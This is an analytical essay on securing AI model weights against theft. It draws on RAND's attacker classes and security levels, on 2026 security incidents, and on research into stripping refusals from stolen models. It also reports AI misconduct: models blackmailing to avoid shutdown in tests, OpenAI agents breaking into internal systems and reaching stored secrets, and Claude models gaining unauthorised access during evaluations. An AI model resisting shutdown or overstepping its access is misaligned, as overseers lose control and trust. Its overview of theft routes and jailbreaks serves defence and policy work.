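# Securing AI model weights against theft: does it help whether alignment is easy or hard?

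## Model weights, alignment difficulty and the argument in outline

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stores them in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Weight security is the effort to prevent such copying. People disagree about how hard alignment will be, that is, how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems do what their developers intend. Several writers on AI safety argue that weight security deserves heavy spending either way. They say that if alignment proves easy, secure weights keep a powerful and obedient tool away from people who would do harm with it, and that if it proves hard, secure weights protect the time that a careful developer needs to get it right.

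### What a copy of the weights contains

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the fixed numbers used in that arithmetic. They start out random. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training adjust the same numbers so that the model follows instructions, writes working code or refuses dangerous requests.

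The research organisation RAND (2024) chose to study the theft of weights rather than of an AI company's other secrets because the weights bring together everything that is expensive about a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). A rival who wanted to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have needed thousands of years of processor time, a vast body of training data and OpenAI's improvements in training methods. A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and its architecture (the plan of its layers), which it may be possible to infer from the weights file. RAND also judged weights easier to defend than the rest. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and much training data comes from public sources, but frontier weights fill terabytes, and most work with a model does not require unrestricted access to the whole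 file.

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model. At that rate, generating the text of a 100,000-word book costs under a dollar, and $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. Training has since become more expensive. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the GPT-4 figure in the same series.

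Even these sums leave out most of the cost of development, because they count only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, other research and unreleased models. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. Developers also pay research staff, who accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model in an earlier Epoch AI study. Whoever steals the weights avoids all these costs for that model. But the weights contain no record of the experiments behind them, so they are a poor guide to building the next model.

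The developer also cannot undo the theft. A company can change a password, close an account or correct a model that runs on its own servers, but none of these steps affects a stolen copy. The filters and monitoring that surround a commercial model stay on the developer's machines, and the new owner can retrain the copy to remove its refusals. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

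### Why experts disagree about alignment

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how much work and time this takes for a highly capable system. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew the possible difficulties on a line running from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, a famously hard problem in computer science. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turned the drawing into a scale on which each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align the system.

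On levels 1 to 3, something like present training is enough if developers apply it carefully. People rate the model's answers, or another AI rates them against written principles, and the model learns to behave in ways that earn good ratings. On levels 4 to 7, good ratings are not enough, because a model could learn to behave well only where somebody can check. Developers would then need AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems, tools that detect deception in a model's internal processing, or risky experiments on contained models. On levels 8 to 10, lessons from weaker systems no longer apply to stronger ones, or developers would have to abandon deep learning, or alignment is impossible. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, found no consensus on how difficult alignment is. It associated the stated views of many AI companies with the lower levels and those of people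 who want to pause AI with the highest levels. Some researchers expect alignment to be either very easy or very hard.

Disagreement about today's models explains surprisingly little of this. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger both lead alignment teams at Anthropic, and both think current models are fairly well aligned. Leike is the more hopeful of the two in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In tests, earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. A modest amount of extra training data and reward design brought such behaviour to about zero in the Claude models released from September 2025 onwards. Leike's plan is to align a system that is only as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and then let it work out how to align stronger systems.

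In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger also supports using AI researchers, but finds the record so far less reassuring. The failures to date were easy to spot because a person could read what the model had written and see that something was wrong. Developers had yet to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. They had also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, which reward a model for gathering money and influence. At the start of 2024 Hubinger gave that kind of training a 20 to 25% chance of proving catastrophic, and nearly two years later still ranked it as the most worrying route to misalignment. The main question is therefore whether success with models that people can check predicts success with models they can't, and evidence from checkable models can only partly answer it. Leike agrees that aligning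 superhuman models is an unsolved problem.

So estimates of the risk remain far apart. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Even people who agree that AI systems mostly behave as intended can disagree about the risk. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (November 2026), RohanS put about 90% on the claim that current systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, and about 80% on this lasting into early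 superintelligence if it is true now. RohanS still thought rare exceptions could carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe. In a reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the first two claims but not the last.

The argument about weights needs only two terms, *easy* and *hard*. Alignment is easy if methods that developers know, or nearly know, are enough. It is hard if it takes new methods and extra time, so that a careless developer would probably fail. Easy covers roughly levels 1 to 3 of the scale, and hard covers everything above. At the very top of the scale, even extra time may not be enough, and Martin thinks the right response there would be to demonstrate the danger and stop.

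### Where the argument comes from

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is makes it difficult to choose policies, because the easy and hard cases often call for opposite ones. For example, improving the present rating-based training makes AI safer if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it may hide the problem while making the systems more capable. A measure that helps in both cases would avoid this conflict. Martin's analysis gives reasons to think weight security is such a measure, though Martin does not propose it. People can misuse an aligned AI however difficult it was to align, so misuse is a relatively bigger part of the problem when alignment is easy. When alignment is harder, the leading projects need time to put better methods into practice.

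Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 about careers in information security as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks. Jeffrey Ladish, then one of two part-time security staff at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, followed this up in 2022 with *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, which focused on artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do. They expected states to hack the organisations that develop it and their suppliers. They argued that better security would reduce existential risk by easing the competitive pressure on developers and by making it harder for incautious or uncooperative groups to build such systems. Both points mainly concern the case where alignment takes care and time. They wrote much less about an aligned model in the wrong hands.

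In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed information security as one of four kinds of work that could lower the risk from misaligned AI. The others were alignment research, standards and monitoring, and AI projects that are both successful and careful. He thought aligning the first roughly human-level systems could plausibly be trivial or fiendishly hard, and he wanted work that would help without a single fixed plan. He thought it was feasible to make theft by a state at least difficult and unreliable, and that a delay of some months could matter a great deal if the leading project used the time for safety research. But he thought security was unlikely to put the world in a very good position if the other three kinds of work went poorly.

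In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) considered both cases. By then he ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. He argued that if somebody steals a well-aligned model, its alignment does not protect anyone, because whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training. He then turned to developers who are unsure whether their model is aligned and whose safety plans depend on caution. A group desperate enough to steal the model is unlikely to carry out those plans, and may instead train it further and race ahead. Ladish called this a selection effect, because the people willing to steal a model are not a random sample of the people who might run one.

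### The premises

The argument works by cases. If theft does serious harm whether alignment is easy or hard, nobody has to settle the dispute about alignment before paying for protection. If it does serious harm in only one case, the decision depends on how likely that case is. The harms can differ in size and kind, but each must be large enough to justify the cost of protection. The argument needs seven premises.

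1. Attackers can steal the weights. This takes people with the skill and the motive, and defences that would fail against them. Ladish guessed in 2024 that most AI companies stood between the second and third of RAND's five security levels, well short of what would stop a leading state. The premise needs a current version of that guess.

2. Theft does serious harm if alignment is easy. The holder of a stolen model would have to be able to do large-scale damage that he could not do otherwise. It would also have to be true that people who defend themselves with equally good models, or better ones, could not prevent most of it.

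3. Theft does serious harm if alignment is hard. Here several things must hold together. The leader, the project with the most capable model, must have a real lead over the follower behind it and be willing to spend some of that lead on safety. Theft must then shrink the lead, and either the thief or the hurried leader must deploy a system with less care than it needed.

4. The thief could not gain as much by other routes. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The premise requires a difference between these routes and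 outright theft that is large enough to matter.

5. Developers can build strong protection in time. Ladish took from RAND's work the possibility that the highest level needs as much as five years of research and development. Defenders would have to finish before the models that justify such protection exist, or find a faster way.

6. The costs are bearable. Ladish's own rough guess for the highest level was a third of an AI company's budget, which would handicap any company that paid it alone. A defender of the argument has to show that the bill is smaller, or that governments can make rivals pay it too or cover part of it themselves.

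7. Protection does not do greater harm elsewhere. Tight security may keep outside researchers away from the models they want to test, and it sits badly with the publication of weights. It may also concentrate power. Ladish thinks the highest level is out of reach without government help, and worries about a government with exclusive control of the technology. The premise has to survive a further possibility, that the developer with the best-guarded weights is itself reckless or malicious.

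## Who might steal weights, and how well they are protected now

Stealing a frontier model can cost far less than training one, so plenty of people have a motive. It is harder to judge who could do it, because the people who know most about hacking by governments rarely discuss it in public. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and the others were security specialists from industry, AI experts who had previously worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access. RAND also looked for real attacks on computer systems of every kind, and used both sources to classify the attackers and the defences that might stop them.

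### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attacking operations, not the organisations behind them, by operational capacity (OC), because a skilled group may put little effort into most of its targets. A gang capable of an OC3 operation counts as OC2 when its attack is merely opportunistic. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the work from weights to research secrets and keeps the same five classes. The figures below are rough upper limits.

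| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
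| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Attackers differ in more than money. Insiders belong in OC3 even if they have little money or hacking skill, because they already have access. An OC4 operation has legal cover and can use the state's power to intercept communications. OC5 adds experts whose methods are years ahead of anything public.

An OC4 operation is cheap for a government. At $10 million, it costs about an eighth as much as training GPT-4 did. The extra cost is lower still for an established agency, which reuses tools and access it has already paid for. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 operations are much rarer. At $1 billion, one costs roughly a quarter of what the US Department of Defense set aside for cyber operations in 2020, so even the richest states have to save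 them for a handful of targets.

Weights would attract an operation on that scale only if they were among a state's most important targets. The models most likely to qualify are those that a company uses internally and has not released. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could use a stolen internal model to speed up their own research and to train smaller, cheaper models that would help them get around American limits on chip exports.

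RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, but a company's own government could also steal its weights. Companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home would find it much harder to keep their weights safe than the analysis implies.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. It found evidence that attackers had used most of them in the real world. It included some newer methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, and a few others because several experts said they knew of secret cases.

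Conventional hacking accounts for 15 of the 38 attack vectors, in four categories: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, misusing somebody's credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system, perhaps by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth category contains attacks specific to AI, such as distillation.

The remaining four categories are closer to traditional espionage. They are unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical access to equipment, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a spy as a job candidate. Physical access covers seven methods, and the list includes armed break-in and military takeover. Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered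 them.

Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a thief needs only one route that works. Secure software won't stop a bribed engineer, and vetting engineers won't help if the thief can get in through a supplier's equipment. If, for illustration, each of the nine categories gave an attacker an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 61%. Closing one category completely would reduce this only to 57%, while halving the risk in all nine would reduce it to 37%.

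### The five security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build such a system.

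To decide which defences belonged at which level, the researchers asked experts to score each attack from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. They then put the defence against each attack into the lowest level where the corresponding attackers could feasibly carry out that attack. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success, so they are not probabilities of theft. Each score also covers only a single operation, and an attacker who can keep trying has better odds.

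For AI companies, the step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important. SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere, but it does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 addresses this risk mainly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and requiring the rest to use software that hinders copying. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

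They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and differed mostly on details over SL3. But some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the optimists are right, a company can get all the protection it needs fairly soon and without great expense. If the pessimists are right, a leading state that badly wants the weights will get them, and most of the money spent on going from SL4 to SL5 is wasted.

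The record of past breaches counts against the optimists. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme. There is little reason to expect an AI company with SL3 defences to do better than all of them. But weights are an unusual target, which weakens the record as evidence for the pessimists. A thief has to get terabytes of frontier weights out, which gives defenders more to watch for than the small program that saboteurs had to get into Iran's centrifuge plant.

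The experts' opinions varied little on conventional hacking, which many people study and many attackers use, but widely on spies, suppliers and physical access. Two of the most disputed methods were side-channel attacks, which recover data from signals a machine gives off as it works, and the use of large stockpiles of software flaws that nobody else has discovered. Public evidence may never settle the dispute, because only a few states are likely to have much experience of either method, and they have good reason to keep it secret.

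### Where AI companies stand

Dean's estimate in *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, was close to Ladish's guess of between SL2 and SL3. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in December 2024 and thought Google might have reached SL3. He saw insiders as the main obstacle to better security. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could interact with model weights in their daily research, and expected the companies to keep this broad access until 2026 because it was useful.

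Dean's forecast also assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with access to a leading American company's most valuable research secrets, or five in every 1,000, are passing them to China. That rate is based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, and nobody has measured the real figure. But insiders are a serious problem for a company with hundreds of trusted staff, because even a very low rate can mean at least one spy.

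Dean's definition of a security level is stricter than RAND's. A company reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. That still leaves considerable risk over time. If an attacker made six successive attempts in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from each one, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

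More recent assessments are less precise but reach similar conclusions. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that security varied across the industry and might not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers had promised to protect their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

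Rapid construction could make that last problem worse. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a report by Lava Labs, which ranked ten security risks in these data centers. The five most serious lie below the operating system, where they are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. The report also found that the fast networks connecting AI chips often lack encryption and proper monitoring, and that unrelated customers may use the same chips one after another. These findings describe the industry in general, and a frontier developer may protect its own weights better.

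People who work on the problem do not expect companies to solve it alone. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority, above any technical defence. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and discloses that it could profit from some of the recommendations, though the disclosure doesn't name deterrence as one of them. The ranking makes sense if companies can't yet keep leading states out, because deterrence aims to make states unwilling to try.

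None of these assessments puts any company at SL4, so in late 2026 the leading developers are probably at SL2 or SL3, and some others are lower. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminals and most of its own disgruntled staff, but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, let alone a top-priority one. The premise that attackers can steal the weights therefore seems right for capable states. For criminals, it depends on the company and on whether its defences work as well in practice as on paper.

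### Leaks, break-ins and an arrest

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks by 2024 is consistent with this, because those leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

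The two kinds of loss require different defences. A developer can prevent leaks like these by not handing out copies, and most frontier developers already keep their best weights private. Leaks are also easy to notice because the leaker wants other people to download the file, whereas a thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to tell anyone.

The known break-ins at AI companies have reached information other than model weights. According to the Cipher Brief, an attacker compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about AI. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email. Design details and trade secrets can help a rival build a model, but they do not provide a finished one.

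Several more incidents became public in 2026. The most alarming for insider risk was the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company found a recording device hidden behind a television. OpenAI used its own AI models to help trace the device to the engineer, whom it fired. It said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings. Ifeng (November 2026) reported that the engineer pleaded not guilty.

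A hidden recorder can't copy a file of several terabytes, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the security of weights. A recorder is better suited to collecting research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as small enough to leak in a casual conversation. The experts they consulted worried most about such ideas being obtained through people. If the allegations are true, an employee hid a device in a room they had no authority to enter, and the company took a few days to find it. Many victims of espionage never discover it at all.

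The same month, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intrusion had not exposed weights, source code or conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

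Business systems are usually easier to enter than the servers that hold weights, so this intrusion does not show that Cathedral could have stolen a model, but it suggests that RAND's table is out of date. The table measures an attacker partly by the number of skilled people and the months of work available, and AI agents can now supply some of both at low cost. A small group with a small budget may therefore be able to do things that RAND would have expected only from a larger group. The attacker may also be an AI agent. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Defenders can use agents too, as OpenAI did to trace the recorder, and it is not clear which side gains more.

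### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

None of the 2026 incidents is a confirmed theft of weights, but this gives little reassurance that no weights have been stolen, even if companies have been at SL2 or SL3 for years. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner does not notice anything missing. A state that has stolen one model will usually want the next one too, and it can keep its access only if nobody finds out. RAND notes that advanced intruders typically stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

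Hearing nothing about a theft is much stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state, because most criminals would need to sell the model, demand a ransom or publish it. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a theft has happened. If criminals were the thieves, there might be a 90% chance that the public would have heard by now, so hearing nothing should reduce the probability of a theft to about 9%. If a state were the thief, the chance of public discovery might be only 20%, so hearing nothing should reduce the probability only to about 44%. The inputs are invented, but any plausible figures would give the same contrast.

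MiniMax, a rival AI company, probably did not have Claude's weights, because it would then have had little reason to collect millions of Claude's answers. This is not evidence against theft by an intelligence agency, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

Dean found a strong consensus among security professionals, polled anonymously at AI security workshops, that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most, and this kind of forecast has no track record. But they also know the defences better than outsiders do, and few of them seem to think those defences would stop a state.

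## If alignment is easy: stolen weights and misuse

If alignment is easy, a developer can build a very capable model that does what the developer intends, such as helping customers with their work and refusing to help with weapons. The remaining danger comes mostly from people misusing the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Alignment protects against this only while the developer controls who uses the model and how.

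### What a thief leaves behind

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can protect it against misuse in several ways, and OpenAI combined most of them when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran separate classifiers (programs that flag suspected misuse), and made the model refuse more often for accounts that looked risky. It also gave a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities before extending it to a wider set of defenders.

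Only the trained refusals, among these protections, are in the weights file. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable for biology and cybersecurity. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable as the same model with classifiers on top. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos, without the extra safeguards.

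The refusals offer limited protection because a model can't identify who is running it. The thief writes all the text the model receives, and can claim to be the developer, present an attack as a security test, or divide a project into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI monitors high-risk users across conversations for such tactics, but nobody monitors a thief running a stolen copy, who can keep trying until something works.

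A thief could also retrain a model that had been trained to obey only its developer, or to care enough about the consequences to refuse any dangerous request. Easy alignment helps the thief do this, because if ordinary training reliably makes a model do what its trainer wants, it should also work for a thief who retrains it.

### Whether refusals can survive tampering

Jeffrey Ladish's group, Palisade Research, tested this on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Ladish reported in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the group had easily removed the model's safety training for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable, and Meta had not built it to resist tampering. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove.

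Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well such methods work. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. Most of the nine involved retraining on harmful material, but two used harmless data to test the accidental effects of ordinary customisation. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%. They graded the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

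All 21 models lost their safeguards. Each model's worst result was above 0.74, and for the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights) it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The limit on lost ability makes these results more worrying, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge is not much use to a thief. When the researchers dropped the limit, one model's test score fell from 59% to 18%.

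Hardening helped little and reduced capability. One hardened model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the original's, but it got about 18% on the knowledge test even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also hardened three models themselves using seven published methods, and none of the methods withstood full-strength attacks. One method cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack. So hardening may stop a half-hearted attempt, but a group that has gone to the trouble of stealing frontier weights will probably keep trying.

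These experiments mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are far smaller than frontier models. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.88 and 0.93 in preliminary tests, so larger size did not protect models in that range. The scores also measure only how willing and plausible the answers are, not whether anyone could carry out the advice.

A more promising defence is to make sure the model never has the dangerous knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that hardened models that still contain harmful knowledge remain vulnerable to simple attacks that involve no retraining. The paper proposes a training method that makes attacks succeed less often, with or without retraining, but it still warns against relying on safeguards that leave the knowledge in place. Hossain and colleagues did not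 study removing the knowledge, and Shah and colleagues call removal technically elusive and fear that it would spoil too many legitimate uses. Removal seems easier for biology, where the worst material is fairly specialised, than for hacking, where finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix.

### How much damage an unguarded model could do

Biological weapons are the usual example of catastrophic misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial that tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google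 DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which is close to what a thief would have.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that beginners partly lack manual skills that people learn by watching. But the group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

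The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of participants to finish without AI and 27% with it, but so few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also included no models from the past year and no trained biologists, who are better placed to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case.

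AI companies have been more cautious about their own models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic first took this position, it called it a precaution because its tests could no longer rule out such help, so the position does not imply that Anthropic has measured the help. Several other developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out such help either, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*.

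Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers and so make new kinds of weapon possible. It did not think Mythos 5.1 had reached this threshold. MCNAIR's reviewers wanted new tests and independent assessments before they would rely on that judgement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) describes the estimates for new weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic gave each capable group a 1 to 10% chance of trying to make something much worse than Covid-19, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and each finished weapon a 5 to 20% chance per decade of being used or accidentally released. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each group, or 1 in 50 for ten groups, which is the high estimate Zvi reports for a decade. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially for accidental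 release.

Even a small increase in these probabilities would be serious. Anthropic noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. By its method, a theft that doubled either the number of capable groups or each attempt's chance of success would double the total risk, though nobody knows whether a theft would do either.

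Anthropic's report rated the overall biological risk as low, but that rating takes the company's safeguards into account. In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed the security of its weights as one of those safeguards. The risk from the same model could therefore be much higher if its weights were stolen.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took control of a computer after the computer's browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions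 to full control. In a test involving 20 serious browser flaws, it found and used two others that nobody had reported. OpenAI ran some of these tests with the access it gives approved defenders, which ordinary customers don't have but someone who stole the weights would.

Models without safeguards have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the models reached the internet only because someone had misconfigured the test environment. The incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that the models' hacking ability extends beyond benchmarks.

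The total damage a hostile group could do with such a model is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *low* ratings don't help, because offensive hacking is not one of the four dangers that its policy formally assesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out this omission and argues that hacking still drove more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else.

The answer also depends on the defenders, who can use the same models to find flaws first. OpenAI is reporting the two new browser flaws to the software's maintainers, and staged access is supposed to give defenders a head start. A theft would do the most harm during that head start. Two years later, software makers might have fixed most of the flaws the stolen model could find, though some hospitals and utilities would probably still be running old versions. Defence against a new disease is slower,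 because even if a model designs a good vaccine in a day, people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

### Whether jailbreaks make theft unnecessary

A sceptic might doubt that theft adds much to misuse, because people already get round the safeguards on models that companies serve. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and its predecessor refused only 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 36% of the time.

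Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms for 11 months. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Zvi mentions a separate incident in which a few contractors got a key that let them talk to Mythos Preview without restrictions.

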